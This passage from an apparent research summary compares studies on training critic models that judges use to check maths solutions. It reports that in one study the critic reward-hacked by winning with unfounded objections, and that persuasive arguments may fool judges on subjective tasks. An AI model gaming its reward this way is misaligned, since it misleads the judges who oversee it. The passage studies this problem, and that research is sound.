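Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but their results were less encouraging. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but reward hacking grew worse as the critic learned to win with unfounded objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their model had room to improve at both solving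 and criticising. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so the reason their results differ is uncertain.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In early tests, Kenton and colleagues found that using a fixed critic worked no better than using the judge alone. But they cite a study by Gould and colleagues (2026) that selected the best of many attempts instead of training a model. In that study, critiques raised accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

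Kenton and colleagues got all their results in mathematics, where a judge can check a disputed step. They warn that in subjective tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.
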